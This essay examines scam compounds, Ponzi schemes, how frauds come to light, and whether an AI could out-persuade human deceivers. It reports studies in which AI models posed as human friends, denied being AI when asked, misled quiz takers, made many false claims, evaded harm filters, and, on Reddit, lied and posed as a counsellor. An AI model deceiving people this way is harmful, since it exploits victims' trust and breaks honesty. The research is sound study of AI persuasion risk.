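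The gangs also target people closer to home. Poppy McPherson of Reuters reports a United Nations estimate that scams cost people in East Asia, South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) estimated 2023 losses at between $18 billion and $37 billion. Losses have probably grown a lot, though the earlier estimate covered only East and South-East Asia.

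*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), cites an estimate of at least 300,000 scam workers from 66 countries. It also cites figures of nearly $44 billion a year for the Mekong region and $64 billion for the whole world. The world figure is lower than UNODC's lowest estimate for part of Asia and the Pacific, so these totals are very rough.

Dividing $43.8 billion by 300,000 workers gives about $146,000 per worker per year, a rough figure because the two numbers don't cover quite the same area. The median Ponzi scheme in Deason and colleagues' sample took in more than $4 million a year, about 30 times as much. The gangs take in billions because many workers each bring in a modest amount.

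Most of the workers came because someone had lied to them about the job or the conditions. Survivors told OHCHR about walled compounds, some larger than 500 acres, with barbed wire and armed guards. The gangs beat and torture people, withhold their wages, impose invented debts on them and sell them to other compounds. Some scammers work there willingly, as Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) notes, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

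Like many of Jones's followers, these workers travelled because they believed a false promise and then could not leave. Their labour is therefore poor evidence of what persuasion alone can get people to do. The money they take from victims is better evidence, because a victim reading texts at home can stop replying at any time. But without forced labour, the gangs would have to pay their workers enough to stay, and the industry might be much smaller.

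### How the gangs divide the work

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside these operations for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of "romance baiting", in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Of the interviewees, 115 had been low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

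They divide the scam into three stages. In the "hook", workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who have little money or seem sceptical. In the "line", they build trust over weeks or months. In the "sinker", senior staff take over and bring the victim onto a fake trading platform, which shows invented profits and often pays out a little real money at first. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the platform demands fees or reports errors.

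The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff worked on contacting targets and building their trust. They followed detailed playbooks, so the gang could train people with no experience rather than find natural charmers.

The small early payouts serve the same purpose as the payments in a Ponzi scheme, but the gang can stop paying whenever it likes. Its victims also rarely know each other, so one who discovers the scam usually has no way to warn the others.

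### Why a crude message can pay

Many scam emails are absurd, with princes and finance ministers offering to share a fortune. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, argues that the absurdity can help the scammer. It treats choosing whom to pursue as a sorting problem, in which a false positive is someone who takes up the scammer's time and never pays. Sending another million emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to answer the replies. A ridiculous message therefore helps to "repel non-viable users", as Herley is quoted in TheJournal.ie's *Why do Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria?*

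Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, and 20 of them could be talked into paying $2,000 each. The scammer spends an average of five hours on each reply before knowing whether the person will pay, and labour costs $5 an hour. A plausible message gets 10,000 replies, including all 20 people who would pay. A crude one gets 100, including 10 of the 20.

| | Plausible message | Crude message |
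|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who reply | 1% | 0.01% |
| Share of repliers who pay | 0.2% | 10% |
| Money taken | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Hours of work | 50,000 | 500 |
| Result at $5 an hour | $210,000 loss | $17,500 profit |
| Result at 5 cents an hour | $37,500 profit | $19,975 profit |

The plausible message loses money at $5 an hour because it attracts 9,980 people who will never pay, but at 5 cents an hour it earns nearly twice as much as the crude one. With these numbers, the plausible message becomes the better choice below about 40 cents an hour.

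In general, a reply is worth answering if p × V is greater than h × c, where p is the chance that the person will pay, V is the amount, h is the hours needed and c is the cost of an hour. At $5 an hour, the scammer should answer only people with at least a one in 80 chance of paying, but at 5 cents an hour, a chance of one in 8,000 is enough.

Cheaper labour doubles the number of victims in this example without making the scammer more persuasive. The ten extra victims would have dismissed the crude message. They are likely to be more careful than the usual victims, and a scammer who pays $5 an hour for labour does better if they never reply.

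But however cheap labour gets, the scammer cannot get more than 20 victims without contacting more people or becoming more convincing. If many scammers sent plausible messages at once, they would also compete for the same 20 people, and everyone might grow more suspicious.

Romance baiting takes a lot of labour per victim, but the sums are large enough to justify it. The average reported loss to cryptocurrency investment fraud was about $117,000. If one conversation in 100 ended in such a loss, each conversation would be worth $1,170 on average, enough to pay for 234 hours of labour at $5 an hour. The gangs still screen out false positives (people who reply but won't pay), but they do it by questioning people early on instead of by sending a silly first message.

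### A week of texting with a machine

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could take over much of this conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested how well one would do in the "line" stage. They told volunteers that they were studying how people form relationships online and would introduce each of them to two partners. Each volunteer texted both partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers did not know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

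The researchers gave the human and AI partners similar invented identities and the same seven-day plan, which was based on real scammers' methods but limited to friendship. The human partners had six hours of training. The AI agent had software that summarised earlier days and made it text at a human pace. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more than the human one, based on an average of three standard questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and weaker for how reliable the partner seemed. About 46% installed the app the AI recommended, and 18% the one the human recommended.

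Those percentages amount to about ten people and four people, so luck could account for part of the gap. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful.

The human partners were weak competition. They worked for the university and chatted as part of their ordinary duties, whereas compound workers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it a very good listener. The AI may have won largely because it was always attentive. That is an advantage in this kind of work, but a more motivated human might have narrowed the gap.

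Nobody in the trial risked any money, and installing a free app for a friendly acquaintance is a much smaller step than selling a house. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, so the study shows little about how an AI would do with strangers who can ignore it. Most of the volunteers had university degrees, and the researchers think they were harder to fool than typical victims. But the volunteers also knew they had joined a university study, which gave them reason to expect that their partners were safe.

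The trial does show that an AI can pass as a human friend for a week. Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it, so there had been detectable signs.

The researchers also tested whether AI companies' safeguards would hinder these scams. They instructed three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to keep up a human identity, then asked each of them in five different ways whether it was an AI. The models denied it every time. Three automatic filters for harmful text also failed when tested on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught almost 98% of fake tax scams, but in the romance conversations it flagged only a few harmless remarks. Such filters look for threats and demands, which are rare in friendly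 chat about someone's day.

The trial used models and filters from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better both at deceiving people and at refusing to, so the results are a better guide to what was possible then than to what scammers can do now.

### AI in real scams

From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of their insiders about AI, and all 34 said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Nobody described a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage or the whole operation.

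Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message. In Herley's terms, the gangs had already used violence to make labour very cheap, so AI would save them less than it would save a scammer who pays wages. Insiders also said the last stage always went to senior staff, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

The gangs still hire people. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that their recruitment advertisements have asked for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and other European languages. The gangs would have less reason to look for these speakers if machine translation were good enough for every part of the scam. According to McPherson, UNODC expects the gangs to adopt AI agents that can find victims and run scams with less supervision, but this was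 still a forecast in July 2026.

In 2025 the IC3 received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams, which often used fake videos of celebrities or business leaders, accounted for $632 million of this. Businesses lost $30 million to email scams involving AI, and victims of romance and other confidence scams lost $19 million. People also reported losing more than $5 million to callers who imitated a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice.

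The true share is probably much higher, since a victim can't tell whether a scammer used ChatGPT to tidy up a message. But these figures don't measure what AI added to the scams. The average loss in investment complaints that mentioned AI was about $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints. For romance scams, the average loss was lower when the complaint mentioned AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000. If AI were making scams far more persuasive, the difference might have been more consistent.

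Individual cases rarely show how much of the conversation AI generated. ABC News' *International criminal groups use technology to expand in, beyond Asia* (2026) includes a photograph of a Massachusetts man with a screenshot of a fake investment app showing a balance of nearly $826,000. He says he lost $400,000. In December 2025 Indian police and the FBI broke up a call centre near Delhi that had deceived more than 600 Americans by posing as technical support staff and government agencies. Victims had reported losing more than $48.7 million, or about $80,000 each.

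People at the top can collect much larger sums. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* reports that American authorities had restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency and seized 503 scam websites. According to OHCHR, in October 2025 the United States charged Chen Zhi, a businessman linked to the Prince Holding Group in Cambodia, and seized 127,000 bitcoins worth $14 billion. Charges are not proof, but if scams produced most of that money, someone who controlled thousands of ordinary scammers kept far more than Madoff or Stanford did and had no investors to repay.

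### What cheap labour cannot buy

The need for workers has limited these scams. The gangs have to recruit, guard and feed them, and bribe officials to leave the compounds alone. Compounds are also easy to find. Raids have forced many gangs to move, though a UNODC analyst told the Associated Press (2026) that "none of the operations stopped" and that some had moved into villas, where they are harder to catch. An AI that handled the hook and the line would need no compound. It could also make scams profitable for people who can't hold workers by force.

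The money still has to reach the scammer, however, and a bank can stop a payment even when the scammer has fully convinced the victim. In 2025 the IC3 asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases, and they froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved. In one of these cases, a Missouri pensioner sent $1.3 million to a criminal posing as a property company. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account, so it alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

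But those 3,900 cases covered only about 6% of reported losses. More than half of all losses involved cryptocurrency, which a bank cannot recall once the customer has sent it. Banks can still question a customer who is about to buy it.

Victims' savings are a harder limit on what a scam can take. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, people in their twenties reported losing about $25,000 on average and people over 60 about $202,000. The simpler explanation is that older people have more to lose, though they could also be easier to persuade. A scammer can push victims into borrowing or selling their homes, but after that there is nothing left to take. Better persuasion might win over more people with savings, but it would not increase the amount each of them has.

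Warnings can also work, even late in a scam. In an FBI programme called Operation Level Up, agents contact people who appear to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam. They reached 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them had no idea anything was wrong. One was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that the calls saved these victims about $226 million, an average of about $60,000 each, though nobody can know how much more they would have paid.

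A public warning, like the one about WinCapita, may be less effective than a call from an agent who knows which fake platform a person is using. But such calls take a lot of work, and the FBI is short of labour too. In the same year, the IC3 received more than 61,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, about 16 for every victim the agents reached. AI could make the FBI's calls cheaper as well.

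## How the deceptions were exposed, and how long that took

When an FBI agent phones the victim of a cryptocurrency scam, the deception ends for that person, but the gang keeps deceiving others. Madoff and Holmes could not keep going this way because their customers and investors all learned the truth at about the same time. A deception is exposed when it becomes publicly known and stops working, which can happen in five ways: the money runs out, an insider talks, an outsider checks the numbers, a journalist or regulator investigates, or the deceiver does something too extreme for anyone to ignore.

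The table lists the first event in each case that actually stopped the deception, leaving out earlier warnings that had no effect.

| Case | How long it ran | What stopped it | Kind of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Ponzi | 7 months | Official inquiries and a former employee's newspaper article | Investigation and an insider |
| Frank | Less than a year after the sale | JPMorgan's test emails bounced | An outsider checked |
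| Ezubao | About 18 months | The Chinese authorities stepped in | Investigation |
| Shakahola | About 4 years | Police found bodies | Investigation |
| Theranos | About 5 years | Former staff went to a reporter and a regulator | Insiders, then investigation |
| WinCapita | About 5 years | The cash was nearly gone and the promoter fled | Money ran out |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About 11 years | The subway attack | Overreach |
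| Madoff | At least 16 years | Customers asked for their money | Money ran out |
| Stanford | About 23 years | New deposits fell short of payouts, and the SEC sued | Money ran out, then investigation |
| Peoples Temple | About 24 years | The murder of Congressman Ryan | Overreach |

Some cases don't fit. Nobody exposed Heaven's Gate, and the Unification Church's fundraising in Japan was public knowledge for decades before the government acted.

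Markopolos was right about Madoff, but that was not enough to stop the fraud. The fraud at Frank ended soon after JPMorgan's emails exposed it, because the bank already owned the company and could act on what it found.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how long deceptions usually last, but larger samples exist for fraud inside companies.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, all of which led to shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the chain of events that brought it to light. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower,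 came forward later.

In about a third of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem. Of the rest, employees exposed 17%, the media 13% and regulators of particular industries, such as aviation, another 13%. Auditors exposed 10%, the SEC 7% and shareholders only 3%. Journalists mattered more in the biggest cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements it led to, the media's share rose to 24%.

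People who come across evidence in their ordinary work have a great advantage over those who have to search for it. A mechanic knows whether an airline is skipping repairs, while an SEC lawyer would have to guess which of thousands of companies to look at.

Financial rewards also help expose fraud. Under an American law against defrauding the government, a person who reports such a fraud can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The law often applies in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere.

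Rules can also change who finds fraud. The share of the cases that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron scandal, when new standards gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud.

Most of these frauds were short. The study's *Internet Appendix* (2010) gives a median length of 1.2 years for frauds exposed by someone outside management. The median was 1.4 years when an employee exposed the fraud and 1.9 years when the SEC did. These figures cover the period named in each lawsuit, so some of the frauds may have started earlier.

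### What the fall of an auditor revealed

A sample of exposed frauds can't show how many stay hidden. Dyck and colleagues estimated this from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest accounting firms. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Arthur Andersen. After the scandal they all had to find a new auditor, and journalists, investors and the new auditors had strong reasons to examine their accounts.

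*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to fall, so the extra scrutiny its former clients then faced could not have deterred anyone from starting that misconduct.

One of their measures was how many companies had to restate, or correct, their published accounts for reasons other than simple clerical errors. The study's totals imply that about 51 of the former Andersen clients did (14.4%), compared with about 117 of the others (4.9%). If false accounts were equally common in both groups, and the scrutiny uncovered all of them at the former Andersen clients, then the true rate at the other companies was also 14.4%, and ordinary scrutiny found only 34% of their cases (4.9/14.4).

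The same calculation gave 29% for frauds that auditors detected, 47% for securities lawsuits and 52% for SEC enforcement actions. The researchers' best estimate, which combines restatements and auditor-detected frauds, the kinds a new auditor is most likely to notice, is that about a third of fraud comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by a third gives an estimate of about 10% for all such fraud, detected or not.

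The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues tested this with eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, and the Andersen clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The estimate also assumes that scrutiny found all the fraud at the former Andersen clients, which is surely false. But if some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is even lower than a third.

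The two-thirds figure for hidden fraud probably doesn't apply to Ponzi schemes. A real company that exaggerates one year's profits may earn enough the next year to cover the gap without anyone ever finding out, but a Ponzi promoter's gap only grows. The study also counts as fraud some things that involve little persuasion, such as failing to tell shareholders about price fixing, and most of the cases ended in settlements that didn't prove intent to deceive.

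### Fraud by employees

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, asks its members about cases in which people cheated their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

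The median fraud lasted 12 months. Employers caught a third of the frauds within six months, but 5% ran for more than five years. Frauds by owners and executives, who can overrule the people meant to check on them, lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Frauds that employers found through surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, while those they learned about from the police had lasted 24.

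ACFE's members can report only frauds that somebody discovered, so the true median is probably longer.

### Why regulators rarely get to a Ponzi scheme first

According to the SEC, most Ponzi schemes collapse because they run out of new money or because investors withdraw theirs. If so, regulators seldom end one before it fails by itself. Ezubao in China and DMG in Colombia were exceptions.

The timing of collapses fits this account. In Deason and colleagues' sample of SEC cases, the only four quarters between 1988 and 2012 in which ten or more schemes ended were all in 2008 or 2009, when many investors needed cash. More schemes also tended to end in quarters when the stock market did badly. But enforcement budgets tend to rise after a crash, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers dated each ending by the SEC's first court filing, so we can't tell from their data whether a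 scheme had already run out of money or the SEC stopped it while it still had some.

After Madoff's arrest, the United States tried to get warnings sooner by paying for them. Since 2011, a whistleblower whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties has been able to receive 10% to 30% of the money. Austin's *What Effect Has the SEC's Whistleblower Award Program had on Ponzi Schemes* compares SEC cases from the seven years before the programme with those from the ten years after it began. Tips of all kinds rose from 3,001 in 2012 to 6,911 in 2020, but Ponzi schemes did not become noticeably shorter. However, the median scheme raised less money and had fewer victims, so the programme may still have helped.

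One likely reason for the disappointing result is that in many Ponzi schemes only the promoter knows about the fraud, so there is no other insider whom a reward could persuade to report it.

### The odds of lasting twenty years

If a deception faces the same chance of exposure, q, every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − q)^n. Half of the schemes in Deason and colleagues' sample lasted no more than 3.1 years, which corresponds to a yearly chance of exposure of about 20%. ACFE's median duration of 12 months corresponds to 50%.

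| Yearly chance of exposure | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

If each scheme had a 20% chance of ending each year, about 11 of 376 would last 16 years or more, as Madoff's did, even if every promoter were equally skilled.

The constant rate is a simplification. It predicts that a quarter of Ponzi schemes would last more than 6.2 years, but the actual figure was 5 years, probably because the risk of exposure increases as a scheme's debts grow. For employee fraud, the formula underestimates the number of long cases. It predicts that 3% would last more than five years, but ACFE found 5%, presumably because some fraudsters were better placed to hide than others.

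Suppose the promoter has k accomplices, each with a 2% chance per year of talking. If they decide independently, the chance of getting through one year falls to (1 − q) × 0.98^k. The next table keeps q at 20%.

| Accomplices | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 4% | 0.15% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.2% | Less than 0.001% |

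One loyal accomplice adds little risk of exposure, but twenty make a long deception nearly impossible to keep secret, even though each would probably keep quiet for decades.

ACFE's data do not show this effect. The median fraud lasted 12 months whether one person, two people or a larger group committed it, though groups of three or more stole almost six times as much as people acting alone. The effect would be hard to see with so few accomplices. Given the much higher rate of exposure in ACFE's data, adding two people who each have a 2% chance of talking would shorten the median by less than a month.

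Accomplices can also make a fraud safer, for example when the person who signs the cheques and the person who checks the accounts are both involved. They don't decide independently whether to talk, because each may face prison if any of them does, and a promoter will choose people who seem likely to stay quiet. Several of Madoff's employees faked records and kept his secret. Theranos was more vulnerable to exposure because many of its laboratory staff could see the failures and hadn't agreed to hide anything.

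### Why warnings failed for years

Anyone who hears a warning has to decide whether to believe the critic or the person accused. Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq, while Markopolos worked for a rival firm and hoped to profit from exposing him. Critics often have something to gain. A short seller, who makes money when a share price falls, has good reason both to look for fraud and to exaggerate it. Dyck and colleagues point out that some short sellers prefer to stay anonymous because speaking openly may lead to lawsuits or lose them access to company information. Anonymity makes their warnings even easier to dismiss.

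Victims may not want to hear that they have been defrauded, because until the fraud becomes public, the balance on their statements still seems to be theirs. An investor who suspects the truth does better to withdraw quietly than to raise the alarm, because an alarm would lead other investors to try to withdraw the same cash. The anonymous investor who complained to the SEC about Madoff in 2005 had withdrawn first. Professionals can also have a financial reason not to expose a fraud. Madoff's feeder funds earned fees on the money they placed with him, and Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who revealed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than those who did not.

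Responsibility is often split among several groups that each hold one piece of the evidence, as the SEC's offices did with Madoff and Japan's police forces did with Aum. Outsiders then take the lack of action as a sign that somebody has checked, as WinCapita's investors did.

Critics can also suffer badly for speaking out. The Peoples Temple and Theranos both threatened critics with lawsuits. Of the employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many told reporters they would not do it again. Whistleblowers face these consequences alone, although most of the benefit goes to strangers.

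### Gains that exposure cannot undo

These delays hurt the victims, but exposure still destroyed Madoff's business, because the fraud worked only as long as his customers kept believing in it. By contrast, Charlie Javice, the founder of Frank, needed JPMorgan to believe her only until it paid for the company.

A deception is far more likely to succeed if it only has to last a short time. At a 20% yearly chance of exposure, one that has to last twenty years succeeds about once in 87 attempts, while one that has to last a month succeeds 98% of the time. The real odds are worse than this when the deceiver asks for a very large sum, because people tend to check more carefully before handing it over, though JPMorgan checked and was still deceived.

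Once a deception is exposed, it matters whether anyone can reverse the deceiver's gain. Madoff's trustee could reclaim money that had gone to other customers, but money that Theranos spent or that scam victims sent in cryptocurrency is much harder to get back. The deaths of Jones's followers and of the passengers whom Aum's members killed in Tokyo could not be reversed at all. In such cases the deceiver has already got what they wanted, though exposure can still prevent further harm and lead to punishment.

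At the same 20% yearly rate, waiting a month before a payment becomes final would by itself expose only about one deception in 50. The wait helps much more if somebody uses it to run a test that the deceiver can't control.

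## Whether the human record limits an AI manipulator

Debt, exposure or a shortage of willing people stopped nearly all of these deceivers, and none of them came close to running a large country. Two bloggers have argued about whether an AI could go further. One, who writes as nostalgebraist, could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the science fiction writer who founded Scientology, but doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" whose cult would attract even people who normally avoid cults.

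Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI, replied that the most extreme case anyone has seen does not prove there is a limit. He compared persuasion to temperature. There is a lowest possible temperature, but it is far colder than an Athenian winter, which Socrates might have thought was close to the limit. Physicists needed careful experiments and a good theory to find the actual minimum. Alexander therefore wants anyone who thinks persuasion stops at Hubbard's level to explain why.

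Alexander also argued that Hubbard only looks like the limit because we stop calling people cult leaders once they go further. His examples were Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of Germany, and Muhammad, a merchant who began by converting his own family and came to rule Arabia. He stressed that he wasn't calling Muhammad evil or manipulative, only extraordinarily good at creating a movement. He worried about an AI that would be even better at creating one.

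### What armies, parties and crises added

Hitler and Muhammad both had a lot of help besides persuasion by the end. As with Stanford's two islands, it is useful to compare how each man did with and without that help.

In May 1928, when the German economy was doing fairly well, Hitler's party won 2.6% of the vote. In July 1932, with more than five million people out of work, it won 37%. The comparison is rough, because Prussia, the largest German state, banned Hitler from speaking in public until after the 1928 election, and his party was much better organised by 1932. But he had been an effective speaker for years, so his party's share of the vote is unlikely to have grown 14-fold without the Depression.

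Even then, he did not have a majority, and his party's share fell to 33% that November. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933 on the advice of conservative politicians who thought they could control him. He then used the police and his party's paramilitaries to arrest opponents and frighten parliament into letting him make laws alone. Alexander mentions an estimate that 90% of Germans approved of Hitler during the war. That figure is hard to interpret because doubters in the dictatorship had as much reason to keep quiet as those at Jonestown did.

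Muhammad's life is harder to study, since the main accounts date from more than a century after his death. According to them, he preached in Mecca for about twelve years and won a few hundred followers at most. In 622 he moved to Medina, where feuding clans accepted him as an arbiter, and eight years later he returned to Mecca with an army of about 10,000. Most of the conquests that Alexander mentions came after Muhammad died, against two empires that had just exhausted each other in a long war. It then took generations for most people in the conquered lands to convert.

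Early Christianity is better evidence about persuasion alone, because it had no army for its first three centuries. The sociologist Rodney Stark, who had studied Moon's first American converts, estimated in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that it grew by about 40% per decade. At that rate, 1,000 believers in the year 40 would become about six million by the year 300, roughly a tenth of the Roman Empire's population. This is only 3.4% a year, and some of the growth came from births. Persuasion without force can apparently win millions of people, but in this case it took much longer than one preacher's lifetime.

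Alexander is right that others who started with words achieved more than Hubbard. But the careers he ranks above Hubbard's show what persuasion can do when combined with a crisis, a party or an army. An AI could use these too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that Lenin failed for years until a war created an opportunity, and that an AI could also wait for one. Hitler's paramilitaries, like Jones's guards, were mostly people he or his party had already persuaded.

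### What a record can prove

Suppose 1,000 people have tried a certain kind of fraud, and the largest took $1 billion. If another 1,000 people with the same mix of skill and luck try it, the chance that one of them beats the record is one half, because the largest of the 2,000 frauds is equally likely to be in either group. If 9,000 people try instead of 1,000, the chance is 90%. These odds hold even if there is a ceiling just above $1 billion, but any new record would then be only slightly larger.

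How much larger the record gets depends on how quickly big successes become rare. In a power-law tail, the chance that an attempt takes more than x is (m/x)^a, where m is the size at which the tail begins and a is a fixed exponent. Among n attempts, the expected number that take more than x is n × (m/x)^a. The largest should be roughly where this number equals one, which gives:

largest take ≈ m × n^(1/a)

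Ten times as many attempts make the record about ten times as large if a = 1, but only about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten) if a = 2. The last column assumes that a = 1 and that the victims have only $50 billion between them.

| Attempts | Record if a = 1 | Record if a = 2 | Record if a = 1 and the pool is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
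| 10,000 | $10 billion | $3.2 billion | $10 billion |
| 100,000 | $100 billion | $10 billion | At most $50 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $1 trillion | $32 billion | At most $50 billion |

With only 1,000 attempts, nobody could distinguish the second column from the last. A record therefore proves that at least that much is possible, but it can't reveal an upper limit far above it. Finding that limit takes separate evidence, such as how much money the victims have.

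We can roughly estimate a from Deason and colleagues' sample of 376 Ponzi schemes. Half of the schemes took in more than $14.7 million, and a quarter took in more than $39 million, which implies that a is about 0.7. If the same exponent held for the largest schemes, the biggest of the 376 would take in about $23 billion, close to the roughly $20 billion of principal that Madoff's customers lost. We should therefore expect about one fraud as big as Madoff's in a sample of that size, so he may not have been an exceptional persuader.

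With the same exponent, ten times as many schemes would produce a record fraud of about $600 billion, which is hard to believe because the promoters would be competing for the same savings and a fraud that large would attract far more scrutiny. The exponent is also uncertain. It is lower among the smaller schemes, so it may well be higher than 0.7 among the very largest.

An AI that ran thousands of schemes at once might beat the human record with no more skill than an ordinary promoter. But the formula assumes that the schemes succeed or fail independently, and a single investigation could expose all of them.

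### AI's record in experiments

Experiments can show how persuasive AI is even without a record of AI frauds to study. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz. Some answered ten two-choice questions while a partner in a text chat tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans won bonuses of £10.

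People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, compared with 62% for people on questions where a human partner tried to mislead them and 55% where the AI did. The AI therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as the humans did. Its lead over the human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each further question. The AI misled its partners even though about 91% of them guessed that they were talking to an AI.

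Larger studies have measured changes in political opinion. Simon describes one in which more than 42,000 people in Britain argued about politics with 19 AI models. The average conversation shifted people's opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and conversations worked 41% to 52% better than a single written message. Training a model to persuade and telling it to use many facts each helped more than making it bigger. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little.

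Hackenburg and colleagues found out more about why facts help by comparing AI with champion debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Limiting it to human speed and length cut that to about 12 and removed its advantage over the coached debaters.

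The total number of claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think that their partner had made things up. Of the people who at first opposed their partner's position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

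Changing opinions isn't the same as changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, some of whom had the chance to sign real petitions or donate to charity. AI could persuade people to do these things, but its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. The best method of changing minds was worse at getting people to act than all eight methods designed to prompt action.

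AI can also influence what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people whose chatbot tried to persuade them chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

### From small requests to life savings

None of these requests asked anyone to give up much. A shopper who likes two books equally loses nothing by taking the one the chatbot recommends. The charity experiment put at most £1 at stake, while investors in the median Ponzi scheme in Deason and colleagues' sample paid in $87,700 each, about 65,000 times as much. People about to spend that much usually take longer to decide and may ask a relative or a bank for advice.

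These experiments, however, give the AI much less time than a con artist has. The political conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas romance scammers take weeks or months and begin with small requests. The short time makes the AI's task harder, although the experiments also make it easier by requiring so little of participants. The week-long texting trial by Gressel and colleagues was closer to a real scam, but it ended with a request to install a free app.

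The effects of a short conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Madoff renewed his influence by sending his customers regular statements, and Jones by speaking to his followers for years. An AI that people talk to every day would have the same opportunity, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of many conversations add up. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, a chatbot's quiet arguments barely changed people's minds, which suggests that the effects don't always add up.

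If AI were already a superhuman persuader outside the laboratory, we should see some sign of it. Tadepalli argues that there is none, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Linch describes a partial exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of the human users, but they also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. People also go to that forum to hear opposing arguments, and they lose nothing by admitting that they were wrong.

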